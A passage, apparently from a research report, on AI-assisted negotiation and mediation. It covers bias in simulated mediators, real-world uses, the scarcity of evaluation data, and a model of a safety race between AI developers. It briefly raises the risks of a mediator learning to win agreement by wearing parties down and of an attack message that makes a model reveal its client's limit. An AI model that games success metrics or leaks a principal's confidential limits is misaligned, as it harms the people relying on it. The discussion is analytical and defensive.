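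If an AI mediator had the same flaw, it might present one offer as a friendly suggestion to one government and as an ultimatum to the other. Neither side would notice, since each would see only its own version. Developers could check for this by running the same mediation in both languages and then having the parties swap languages.

The maritime council was the closest thing to a neutral party in this simulation, but in English it was the most coercive player. In its private reasoning, it refused to endorse any compromise that would violate the law of the sea. That may be proper for a legal auditor, but a mediator who acted that way would have trouble keeping the parties in the talks.

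A mediator might also expect different things of different countries. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used 722 United Nations Security Council records to test how four small or older models portrayed the five permanent members. It concluded that the models leaned toward Britain, France and the United States and against China and Russia.

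In the most convincing test, four models predicted how each permanent member of the UN Security Council had voted on 66 draft resolutions that failed. All four overestimated support from Britain, France and the United States. GPT-4o-mini predicted far more obstruction from China and Russia than their records show. The other three models were much closer, though they somewhat overestimated China's support.

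The evidence of hostility toward Russia comes largely from a weaker test. Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told the models that each had failed because of a veto, and asked who had most likely cast it. Mistral's model named Russia about nine times out of ten. The researchers count this as bias because nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But the model had to name someone, and Russia is a reasonable guess because Britain and France have not used their vetoes since 1989.

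A mediator's excessive optimism about one side can do as much damage as its suspicion of the other. If it overestimated American support for a draft, it might spend weeks persuading the other parties before the United States rejected the text. Suspicion of Russia could hurt or help Russia, because a mediator that expected it to refuse might give up on it early or offer it extra concessions.

Hiding the countries' names from the mediator may not be a reliable remedy, because the trade records suggest that the model would often identify them anyway. It would be safer to ask each government what it wants instead of having the model infer it, and to test the mediator on pairs of disputes in which the countries swap roles.

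### Simulated mediators

A few simulations include a mediator. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) adapted six Harvard teaching cases on negotiations with several parties and several issues, including one over a drug company's contract with a health insurer. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, and GPT-4.1 played the mediator, which had to decide when to speak.

The researchers compared a basic mediator with a "socially intelligent" one, which looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication before choosing how to respond. GPT-4.1 also scored how much the parties agreed at each point. The table shows how much agreement rose during the talks, in points out of 100.

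| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Basic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator helped parties who were competing and made no difference to parties with no particular style. Parties who were avoiding conflict did better without a mediator. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be noise.

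Liu and colleagues suggest that a mediator who intervenes often can disrupt an emerging agreement. More specifically, the mediator may have pulled the conflict-avoiding parties back to the hard issues when they had been instructed to settle the easy ones first, which is a sensible way to negotiate. That would lower the agreement score in the short run, even if it led to a more durable deal later.

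The study also found almost no correlation (0.01) between GPT-4.1's rating of an intervention's quality and the later change in agreement. Anyone choosing a mediator by reading its transcripts could therefore easily pick the wrong one. The agreement score is also limited because it reflects a cooperative tone and shared goals as well as acceptance of terms, and the model that assigned it was also the mediator.

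In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The model DeepSeek-V3 played both the mediator and the parties. A mediation counted as successful if every party accepted the final proposal.

When the parties had no special instructions, 82% of mediations succeeded. The rate fell to 29% if one party competed, 11% if all of them did, and 37% if all of them avoided conflict. When all the parties were accommodating, 97% of mediations succeeded, but the parties were no more satisfied than usual. If developers judged a mediator only by its success rate, it could learn to get this kind of result by wearing people down.

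These figures do not show how much the mediator contributed, because the main experiments did not include runs without one for comparison. The 82% may largely reflect how readily language models agree with each other. The simulated mediators also missed many relevant legal provisions, which would matter in a real dispute. DeepSeek-V3 cited only 30% of the provisions that human experts had listed for each case, and only 36% with a search tool.

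Chen and colleagues say that legal experts could hardly tell the simulations from real mediations. But the court's database leaves out what the parties and mediators said, so the simulations were compared with dialogues that legal experts had reconstructed for 20 cases from the same summaries. The simulations therefore matched what experts thought a mediation would look like. Each simulation ended when the parties accepted or rejected the proposal, before anyone had to carry out an agreement by paying money or moving out of a house.

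## Use in real negotiations

Outside the laboratory, most negotiators who use AI seem to use it to prepare their own side, for example to summarize documents, analyze a situation or improve a draft. Some companies also let AI delegates bargain with their suppliers. Most accounts of these uses come from people who use, build or sell the tools, so they are stronger evidence of how negotiators use AI than of whether it gets them better deals.

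### A Russian envoy's drafts

Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, is one of Russia's negotiators on the war in Ukraine. At an AI conference in Moscow on 27 November 2026, he said that AI can help prepare for international talks, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев*, 2026). He said a negotiator can load data into a model and ask what an agreement would look like, then ask how to make the agreement reflect Russia's position more fully and support it with better arguments. He added that people must always check the results.

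*У Путіна залучають ШІ до підготовки мирних переговорів* (2026), on the Ukrainian site bigmir)net, cited the outlet Astra and presented Dmitriev's use of AI as preparation for peace talks with Ukraine. His quoted remarks are less specific. In the longer version that АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) took from the agency TASS, he spoke of "some diplomatic agreement" and of what a person can ask an AI system. He may well use AI on drafts of a Ukraine deal, but he did not say so in those remarks.

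Dmitriev praised Russian models but did not name the one he uses. АПН pointed out that he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, an American chatbot. An envoy who puts a confidential draft into a foreign company's system may reveal his position to that company before the other side sees it.

An AI adviser's effect on the chances of agreement depends a good deal on what its user asks. Suppose the laboratory starts from the 70/70 deal with the drug company and asks its adviser for changes that reflect the laboratory's position more fully. The adviser might suggest the 85/35 deal, which the company would reject because 35 is below its reservation point of 40. If the laboratory instead asked how each draft looks to the company, the adviser might help it find terms the company would accept.

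Similar public statements from other governments appear to be rare. Governments seldom discuss how they prepare for talks, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Any official with access to an ordinary chatbot could do what Dmitriev described.

### Climate negotiators in Bonn

In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries tried AI software at the United Nations climate campus in Bonn. ComplexChaos, a Silicon Valley startup, supplied the software and ran the project with the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations. The software interviewed participants, suggested questions, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and summarized their contributions as they worked. UN climate talks can involve more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents in a few days, which is a lot for a small delegation to handle.

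The Bonn project is unusual because the AI helped negotiators from several governments at once find common ground. In that respect it resembles an AI mediator, but the participants were not opponents, and none of them had to win concessions from an unwilling country. African countries usually coordinate their positions before negotiating with the rest of the world at climate summits, and the session helped with that kind of preparation.

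*How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, a World Economic Forum article by the people who run ComplexChaos, reports that coordination time fell by 60%, empathy rose by 35%, and 91% of participants said they had found insights they would otherwise have missed. All of these figures come from feedback after the session. The article does not say how many people took part or what the 60% was measured against. That figure may only reflect participants' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI.

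Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret. A group that takes four hours instead of ten may have organized its work better or discussed less. Comparing it with a second group that works through the same agenda with a human facilitator would help separate these explanations. It would also show how much of the benefit came from the AI rather than from setting aside time to prepare together.

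Participants' comments suggest a more modest benefit. Sambou Kinteh, from Gambia's environment ministry, said it felt like having someone in the room with him although he was negotiating alone. That could be valuable to a delegation of one or two people even if the final treaty text stays the same.

### Tools for diplomats

The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, is developing AI tools for diplomats in a project called MOVE 37. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) describes a February 2026 session where the project's researchers presented plans to support four stages of a negotiation: research, analysis, strategy and the talks themselves. The tools would include programs that gather and check documents, dashboards that track each country's position, a place to try out strategies, and live transcription and translation. The team had prototypes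 and was interviewing current and former diplomats, but it did not report results from real negotiations.

Gabriela Ramos worked on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 countries negotiated during the pandemic and which drew 55,000 comments. She said AI could have mapped where the countries stood. This is a promising task because officials can check the results by reading a few hundred comments and counting how many the AI got wrong.

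Advice on strategy is harder to check. The Belfer researchers noted that positions change as the parties react to each other, that negotiators deliberately mislead, and that it is often unclear what would count as success. A dashboard that treated every public statement as sincere would record bluffs as real positions. If the laboratory claimed to care deeply about patents so that it could trade them away later, the dashboard might advise the company to offer patents first.

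The speakers also saw different purposes for the tools, though the same dashboard could serve both. Ramos said nobody should build them to "beat the person in front of me", while the project's head, Michael McQuade, expected them to give negotiators a competitive advantage.

In *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington used language models to explore how the war in Ukraine might end. They collected documents on past peace negotiations and set up the models to draw on them before answering. They also gave the models worked examples and arranged the questions to follow the order in which governments make decisions. These steps should produce more relevant suggestions than asking a general chatbot for a peace plan.

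The project is research on possible settlements and does not show that negotiators used AI in actual talks. Its method is also limited because past agreements show what governments were once willing to sign, but a clause can be common in peace treaties and still fail to keep the peace. Better prompting would not remove this limit. A model would need separate information on which agreements lasted, and even then it would be hard to determine whether a clause had helped or had simply appeared in easier cases.

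### What practitioners ask for

Humanitarian negotiators bargain with armed groups and local authorities for access to people who need aid. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI could support this work. More than a hundred negotiators, from organizations including Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and the United Nations, joined a summer program on AI in 2024. They and their colleagues were already experimenting with AI on their own, without tools designed for the job.

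The negotiators wanted help understanding the context of a case and exploring possible compromises more than they wanted recommendations. They also tolerated occasional mistakes and biases in the AI's answers, but they were used to checking information with colleagues, which makes this less risky. An invented fact in a list of considerations does limited harm if someone checks it before the talks, but it could do much more harm as a hidden premise of a recommendation.

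*Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* reports on interviews with 13 experienced negotiators, who wanted help analyzing cases and coming up with ideas but worried about confidentiality and bias in the models. Confidentiality is especially important in their work because a leaked note about a local commander could endanger the people who supplied the information.

Their preference for analysis over advice looks sensible given how current models perform. The Institute for Integrated Transitions, or IFIT (2026), asked six leading chatbots for advice on conflicts in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. The chatbots averaged 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier, and the best, ChatGPT, scored 47. These scores depend on what IFIT counts as good advice, but they suggest that the models are improving and that negotiators should still treat their recommendations with caution.

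Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators*. The mediators had an average of 13.6 years of experience and worked in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, mostly on workplace, family and business disputes. Sixteen wanted an AI system that could support a session without taking it over, and ten wanted live notes or suggested questions. Others wanted to hand off routine work such as scheduling, consent forms and first drafts of an agenda.

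The mediators were describing help they would like, so the interviews are not evidence that these tools work. Their accounts also show that much of a mediator's job is hard to see in a transcript. A system that receives only typed positions may miss the reason a dispute matters to someone. One mediator described a party who demanded a lower thermostat setting, and whose real concern might turn out to be an uncle who had died of pneumonia. Another doubted that AI could read subtle nonverbal cues.

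Garcia Ayala and colleagues also argue that an AI assistant would create new work for the mediator, who would have to supervise it and sometimes defend or overrule it. The assistant would need a rule for whose wishes come first when the mediator, the parties and the paying client disagree. Suppose an employer pays for mediation with an employee and wants a quick settlement, but the employee needs more time. An assistant that puts the employer first might push for an early agreement, and the mediator would then have to explain why a supposedly neutral process was rushing the employee.

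The AI Negotiation Forum, an online meeting of practitioners and researchers, surveyed negotiators, mediators and diplomats in October and November 2026 and plans to discuss how AI is changing their work at its January 2027 meeting. The survey may provide better information on how common these uses are, but it may overstate them, because people who answer an AI forum's survey probably use AI more than their colleagues do.

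### Bargaining with suppliers

Companies have gone further than governments in letting AI negotiate. An early and well-known example is Walmart, which began using a chatbot in the early 2020s to negotiate payment terms and discounts with smaller suppliers, whose contracts its human buyers had little time to discuss. The chatbot acted as Walmart's AI delegate in negotiations with people at the suppliers.

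Others have followed, but many are still at an early stage. CAPS Research, which studies corporate purchasing, describes live deployments in a 2026 report on negotiation bots and attributes the many stalled pilots to scattered data, weak governance and companies that are not ready. EFESO's *AI in Procurement*, based on 2026 interviews with 50 European purchasing chiefs, likewise finds that most organizations are still experimenting. EFESO advises companies on such projects, so it has some reason to stress how much work remains.

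Scattered data is a serious problem for an AI delegate. To judge an offer, it needs data on what the company paid last year, how much the company will order and which other suppliers could do the job. If three departments keep that data in separate systems, the delegate may accept a higher price than another department has already negotiated. A more capable model would have the same problem unless someone gave it access to the records.

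When a purchasing department reports savings, it usually means the department paid less. That money may have come from the seller, as in Anthropic's Project Deal. But a deal can also benefit both sides. For example, a retailer owes a supplier $1 million, and the supplier borrows at 12% a year while the retailer borrows at 4%. Payment 30 days early is worth about $9,900 to the supplier and costs the retailer about $3,300, so they can trade early payment for a discount and share a gain of about $6,600.

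| Deal | Discount | Retailer's gain | Supplier's gain | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early payment for a small discount | $6,000 | $2,700 | $3,900 | $6,600 |
| Large discount and nothing in return | $20,000 | $20,000 | −$20,000 | $0 |

Judged only by discounts, the second deal would look more than three times as successful as the first, although it creates no value for the two companies together. A supplier that loses $20,000 may also raise its prices the next year or lower its quality. To judge an AI delegate properly, the retailer would need to track how the deal affected the supplier and what happened after both companies signed.

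### Why neutral use lags behind

The documented uses differ in what the AI does, but the AI usually works for one side.

| User | What the AI does | Whom it serves | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirill Dmitriev | Suggests and strengthens drafts | Russia | Dmitriev, through news agencies |
| Negotiators from nine African countries | Asks questions and summarizes views | The whole group | The startup that supplied it |
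| Humanitarian negotiators | Helps analyze cases | Their own organizations | Researchers who work with them |
| Corporate buyers | Bargains over prices and terms | The buyer | Purchasing researchers and consultants |

None of these cases involves an AI mediator between opposing governments. One could exist in secret, but human mediators seem to be considering more limited roles for AI. CSIS and the Doha Forum, an annual diplomatic conference in Qatar, held a workshop on the subject with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* suggests that AI could help summarize information, translate, explore scenarios and monitor signed deals. It also warns that AI could undermine a mediator's neutrality, confidentiality or control of the process.

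One side can start using AI on its own much more easily than all sides can adopt an AI mediator. An envoy can consult a chatbot without asking the other side. An AI mediator needs every party's consent, and the parties would have to agree on who built it, who runs it and who can read what they tell it. Governments in conflict may be unable to agree on these points.

This partly complicates Forethought's prediction that diplomats will adopt these tools later than businesses. Diplomats may be slow to accept AI mediators, but they can already use ordinary chatbots as advisers. Public money would therefore probably add little by speeding up general-purpose advisers, and would be better spent on neutral tools that no single government has much reason to build. However, governments may not want neutral tools, in which case building them sooner would not get them used.

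### What would count as an improvement

A satisfied user cannot say how the same negotiation would have gone without AI. Organizations also choose where to use it and may start with simple contracts and willing suppliers, so a high rate of agreement could reflect the choice of cases rather than the AI's effect. Startups and consultants are less likely to write about failed pilots than successful ones.

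People also disagree about what counts as success. Several of the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed cared more about whether the parties could talk civilly afterward than about whether they signed an agreement. One described people who agree to disagree, let the matter go and return to work without a written settlement. This outcome would count as a failure if success were measured by signed agreements.

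Many public bodies have not yet set up the evaluations that would address these problems. At the Belfer session, Robyn Scott, who runs the public-servant training company Apolitical, described a survey of 5,000 officials. According to Digital Watch, more than 90% saw great potential for AI in the public sector, but many pilot projects lacked systematic evaluation. The survey covered public servants in general, so it may not describe foreign ministries well.

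Purchasing is the most practical place to run a better test. A large retailer could randomly assign thousands of similar contracts to an AI delegate or to its usual process, count talks that end without a deal as failures, and check a year later how the retailer and the supplier had fared. It would need about 1,470 contracts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the agreement rate from 60% to 65%, and some retailers have that many suppliers.

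No foreign ministry negotiates thousands of similar treaties, and secrecy would keep outside researchers from studying most of those it does negotiate. A ministry could still test parts of the work, for example by giving the same 55,000 comments to an AI system and a team of officials and comparing their speed and errors. A good result for the AI would show that the ministry could prepare faster, but not whether its treaties would be any better.

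## Why there is so little data to test these tools on

Governments can seldom run trials like those a large retailer could run on its suppliers, and researchers outside government have published few tests that could make up for this.

### Twelve papers out of 79,954

Pozniak and Sania tried to measure the shortage. They merged three overlapping collections of research on AI, AI governance and statecraft, and kept 79,954 records dated from 2018 to April 2026. A keyword search picked out titles and abstracts that mentioned AI, evaluation and foreign policy. GPT-5.5 then labeled 870 promising records, along with 500 that the search had rejected. The researchers checked the strongest candidates by hand and were left with twelve papers.

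Five of the 12 test AI directly on foreign-policy questions, for example by comparing how models and human experts behave in the same wargame. The other seven use games as a stand-in, and six of those use the board game Diplomacy. At least three of the six use a version in which players cannot send each other messages, so it involves no talks. None of the 12 appears to test an AI mediator.

The exact count deserves little weight because some papers may describe a relevant test only in the full text, which the screen did not cover. Pozniak and Sania cite CFPD-Benchmark and a benchmark built on United Nations records, but neither is among the 12.

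Their check of 500 rejected records also does not rule out many missed papers. It found no missed foreign-policy evaluation, but if 0.6% of the rejected records were relevant, a sample that size would have a 5% chance of containing none. At that rate, the roughly 77,000 rejected records would include about 460 missed papers. The true number is probably much smaller, because the search found all 17 papers that the researchers had chosen in advance to test it.

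The screen could not cover classified work either. Governments and their suppliers may have good unpublished tests. Those tests would help the governments that own them, but not a small country deciding whether to trust an AI mediator offered by a larger one.

Neighboring fields have much more research. The same screen accepted 310 papers on cyber and information operations and 85 on bargaining or cooperation in general, so the shortage seems to have more to do with foreign policy itself than with a lack of people who know how to test AI.

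### What an evaluator cannot see

Governments have the most reason to withhold the records that would be most useful for testing these tools. A full transcript shows how a negotiator bluffs and when they give way, which the other side could exploit next time. Public records are a poor substitute. The World Trade Organization minutes that Banerjee and Dasgupta collected contain 26,219 statements, but if two governments settle a dispute in private, the minutes will show only that one of them stopped raising the complaint.

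Even a complete transcript would not show what the parties really wanted. Suppose an archive shows the laboratory and the drug company splitting both issues evenly. The deal would look fair and complete to an evaluator who didn't know how much each side valued each issue, and so couldn't see that they had missed 40 points. If the laboratory had exaggerated its interest in patents, an evaluator who believed it might mark a mediator down for proposing the best trade.

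Nobody can observe how the same talks would have gone without the tool. Comparing past disputes with and without a mediator can be badly misleading, because parties often bring in a mediator only after failing to settle on their own. Suppose a mediator raises the chance of agreement by ten percentage points in every dispute, but 90 of 100 mediated disputes are hard and 90 of 100 unmediated ones are easy. The mediated disputes could still end in agreement less often.

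| Disputes | Agreement without a mediator | Agreement with a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% |
| All | 74% | 36% |

The mediator helps in both kinds of dispute, but the bottom row makes mediation look harmful. Researchers can correct for a dispute's difficulty only if they can measure it. The choice of mediator may also distort the record. Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. If so, past cases understate what a good mediator could do.

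There is also no single measure of success. A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival from the same agreement, and how much each should count is a political choice. The result also depends on when the evaluator looks. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms-control agreements in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In that data, 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, though the number is 25 in newer United Nations records.

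One study found no significant link between the share of signatories that failed to ratify a treaty and how much verification it required, whether it had ways to handle disputes, or whether it had two parties or many. A null result from so few treaties is weak evidence, and domestic politics may matter more than the text. But the result is a reason to doubt that grading an AI system's treaty drafts would show whether legislatures would accept them.

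It takes years to see whether a peace agreement lasts. Nearly four in ten peace agreements of the past 50 years failed within five years of signing, according to Stowe in *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds*. *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories* reports that three out of four comprehensive accords kept the peace, but that figure covers only fighting between the parties that signed. When those parties resumed fighting in conflicts over territory, they most often did so after the five-year mark, so a five-year study would record many of those failures as successes.

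Following one agreement closely is a large project. Stowe describes how the researcher Madhav Joshi tracked 578 commitments from Colombia's 2016 peace accord through April 2023. By the time anyone had a similar record of an agreement mediated by an AI, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

For many agreements, there may never be a record of whether the parties complied. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of the agreements in the Uppsala database have no oversight of any kind. For those agreements, an evaluator would not even have the parties' own reports on compliance.

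### How many negotiations a trial would need

Random assignment would solve the problem of comparison, since chance would decide which talks got the tool. Suppose half of all negotiations end in agreement and an AI mediator would raise that to 60%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The number they need in each group is

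*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risk and detection chance. Both groups together need 770 negotiations. If the tool raised the rate only to 55%, each group would need about 1,560.

The world does not have that many peace negotiations. *Peace Talks in Focus 2025*, a yearbook from the Barcelona peace research center Escola de Cultura de Pau, counted 53 peace processes in 2025, of which 22 were international and 48 involved a third party. Seven processes had dropped off the list since the year before and the total rose by one, so only about eight were new. At that rate, it would take nearly a century to get 770 new ones. Even if researchers could randomize the 48 with third parties, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to about 85%.

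Databases of agreements are bigger, but they omit the talks that failed, so researchers cannot use them to calculate how often talks end in agreement. PeaceRep's *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset now updated to Version 10* (2026) lists 2,257 agreements from 1990 to 2025. Of the 63 signed in 2025, 30 came from Colombia. Wise's *Gender References in Peace Agreements in 2025* counts only 17 peace processes that produced agreements that year.

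A second database covers attempts at mediation whether or not they succeeded. PeaceRep's *New data reports highlight the changing nature of peacemaking* describes 1,344 mediation and related events, which sounds like plenty until one learns that they come from just eight conflict settings. Events in the same war tend to go well or badly together. If researchers gave the tool to mediators in four of the settings and not in the other four, the number of independent cases would be closer to

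1,344 / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

where *m* is the average number of events per setting, here 168, and *r* is how strongly outcomes within a setting are correlated. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the 1,344 events to the equivalent of about 144. Assigning the tool meeting by meeting would not help much, because what a mediator learns from it in one meeting carries over to the next.

Arms control agreements are rarer still. The Uppsala database lists 128 from 1817 to 2021, about one every 19 months. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that it is hard for states to get enough monitoring to detect cheating without so much that it endangers their security. Better record-keeping would therefore not add hundreds of treaties to the data.

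### Cases the model may already know

Historical cases are also hard to use as tests because a language model's training data may include accounts of them. If researchers gave a model the briefing papers for Camp David and it proposed returning Sinai to Egypt in exchange for peace, it might be reasoning well or reproducing what happened in 1978 from its training data.

Removing names does not reliably prevent this, because the models that Banerjee and Dasgupta tested could usually identify the accused government without them. A model that can tell which dispute it is reading may also recall how it ended.

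One fix is to test only on disputes that began after the model's training ended, but these are few, many have no outcome yet, and the set has to be rebuilt for each new model.

### Tests that are possible now

The most practical option is to test AI on one piece of diplomatic work at a time. Pozniak and Sania suggest tasks such as mapping each side's interests, detecting signs of escalation, listing policy options, reviewing draft clauses and tracking compliance. They would write a task card for each task, specifying what information the system receives, what may be wrong with it and what the human official remains responsible for. The scoring rules would separate what anyone can check from what needs expert judgment, and list the questions the test cannot settle.

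To test AI draft review, a ministry could plant 20 ambiguous clauses in old treaty texts and compare how many the AI and officials each find alone with how many they find together. This would measure reliability well, but it would not show how the separate tasks of a mediation combine. For example, a mediator can describe every position correctly and still propose a compromise before either side is ready to consider it.

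Some critics think nobody should benchmark foreign policy at all, because a score can hide a political judgment. Pozniak and Sania agree that ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would be useless, but it is much harder to object to counting the clauses a model misses.

Role-plays in which professional negotiators play for assigned points come closer to testing the whole job. They would score joint gains, and a score carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome, so trials could be smaller. About 63 negotiations in each group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, though a smaller effect would need more. Bergen and Kraus recruited professional mediators for their study of preparation, so recruitment is possible. But diplomats in a role-play don't answer to a minister or have real secrets to protect.

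Language models can play the parties at far lower cost. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, had AI agents search the web for real disputes in eight fields, from health care to international relations, and rewrite them as scenarios with scored issues. They kept 40 that simulated parties had failed to settle three times in a row without a mediator. They then measured how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removed:

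gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

Raising agreement from 0.40 to 0.60 would count as a gain of one third, which is roughly what the best of eight models achieved. The automatic scores correlated strongly with human experts' scores (0.82), which is good evidence that the automatic scorer rates conversations much as experts do, but not that the simulated parties behave like real ones. The mediator was also given only what the parties said openly, so the test left out private interviews, which are among the main reasons for wanting an AI mediator.

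Researchers could test these tools on real negotiating positions by using archived talks. They could stop the record at a certain date, ask the AI for the next draft and compare it with what the governments did. This measures whether the AI can follow a long dispute and anticipate objections. But the archive doesn't show how governments would have responded to a proposal nobody made, so a compromise better than the historical one could look like a mistake. The AI may also have seen published records in training. A foreign ministry could at least avoid that problem by running the test on its own unpublished files, inside its own network.

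An AI system could also work alongside a real process without influencing it. Forethought proposes this for arbitration, where the AI would receive all the evidence and reach its own conclusion, but the human arbitrator's decision would stand. This suits arbitration because the AI's conclusion can be compared with the arbitrator's ruling. The method would work less well for mediation, since a mediator's value lies partly in changing the conversation, which a silent system cannot do.

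A parallel test of mediation could still be useful if the parties saw the AI's proposal after signing their own agreement. If both preferred the proposal, they could adopt it as a post-settlement settlement, which would be much better evidence than a polite survey answer. The parties would first have to let the system read their papers, and those with the most sensitive secrets would probably refuse.

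Commercial and civil disputes are numerous enough for a proper trial. The test set in *ProMediConv* (2026) contains 972 legal mediation cases from China, although it covers only text and one legal system. A court or online marketplace with a steady flow of small claims could randomly offer an AI mediator in half of them, reach 770 cases, and check within months whether people had paid what they promised. The parties would have real money at stake and reasons to mislead the mediator.

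Such a trial would show whether AI mediators find deals that people keep when a court can enforce them. Governments usually have no such court, so a good result would provide little evidence about commitment problems. It would still be the strongest available evidence on whether AI mediators can get wary parties to reveal enough for a trade, a task common to mediation between companies and between states.

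### Whether better tests would train better manipulators

Developers can use any benchmark as a training target, so a test of how well a system infers hidden priorities can also be used to make it better at inferring them. Mediators need that skill to find trades, but negotiators can use it to find the other side's weak points. Pozniak and Sania accept that better evaluation could improve systems for coercion and deception. They would generally encourage public release but restrict access to tests that explore vulnerabilities, using expert panels or secure facilities where auditors can run the tests.

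Controlled access makes most sense for specific attacks, such as a message that gets a particular model to reveal its client's limit. It would do less to slow the development of tough bargainers, because companies can train them without a public benchmark. The program that Lewis and colleagues built in 2017 improved by bargaining for points against an earlier version of itself. Another drawback of restriction is that whoever controls access decides which countries can learn about flaws in a mediator they are being asked to trust.

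Tests of neutral conduct carry less risk. They might check whether a mediator keeps a secret, or whether it treats two countries the same way when they swap roles. Researchers could publish the methods and withhold only the specific cases, which would also keep those cases out of the next model's training data.

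## Could it help AI companies and governments limit a race?

The most ambitious claim for AI negotiation support is that it could help AI companies and governments agree to slow a dangerous race. How much it could help depends on what is preventing an agreement now. An AI mediator could help a lot if nobody has found acceptable terms, or if the parties are hiding what they would accept. It would help much less if they expect each other to cheat, and hardly at all if one of them wants the race to continue.

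### Why developers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

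A team scores 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 0.5, everyone's capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose total safety, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, until overtaking no longer pays. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must go just below *s* − 0.2, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5*s*. The two are equal when

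*s* − 0.2 = 0.5*s*, so *s* = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Halving the enmity to 0.25 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8. One way to do this is to promise the loser a share of the benefits. If the winner alone provided that share, it would give up one seventh of a successful project's value. It would keep about 0.86, and the loser would end up with about 0.64.

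| | No deal | Winner shares one seventh |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster | 60% | 20% |
| Leader's expected score | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Follower's expected score | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Both teams gain a lot, so the bargaining range is wide, and a mediator could help them find a share they both accept. But the follower is due its share only after the leader has built extremely powerful AI, when the follower may have no way to collect it. If the follower doesn't expect to receive its share, the enmity is still 0.5 and the leader has to go back to a safety of 0.4. This is the kind of commitment problem Powell found behind many wars.

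A competitor outside the deal can also undo much of its benefit. Suppose a third team is 0.3 behind the leader, has an enmity of 0.5 and gets no share. By the same reasoning, the leader's safety can be at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, however large a share it gives the second team. A pact between two American companies could face this problem from a Chinese company or a third American one.

The model is much simpler than the real race. It has one winner and one moment of danger, whereas real companies release many AI systems and can learn from small accidents. Its figures show how the incentives work and are not estimates of the actual risk.

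### When it is dangerous to know your rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that information can make a race more dangerous. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability matters more and skimping on safety gains a team less. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

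| *μ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones. For example, a leader ahead by only 0.05 in capability would choose a safety level of 0.1.

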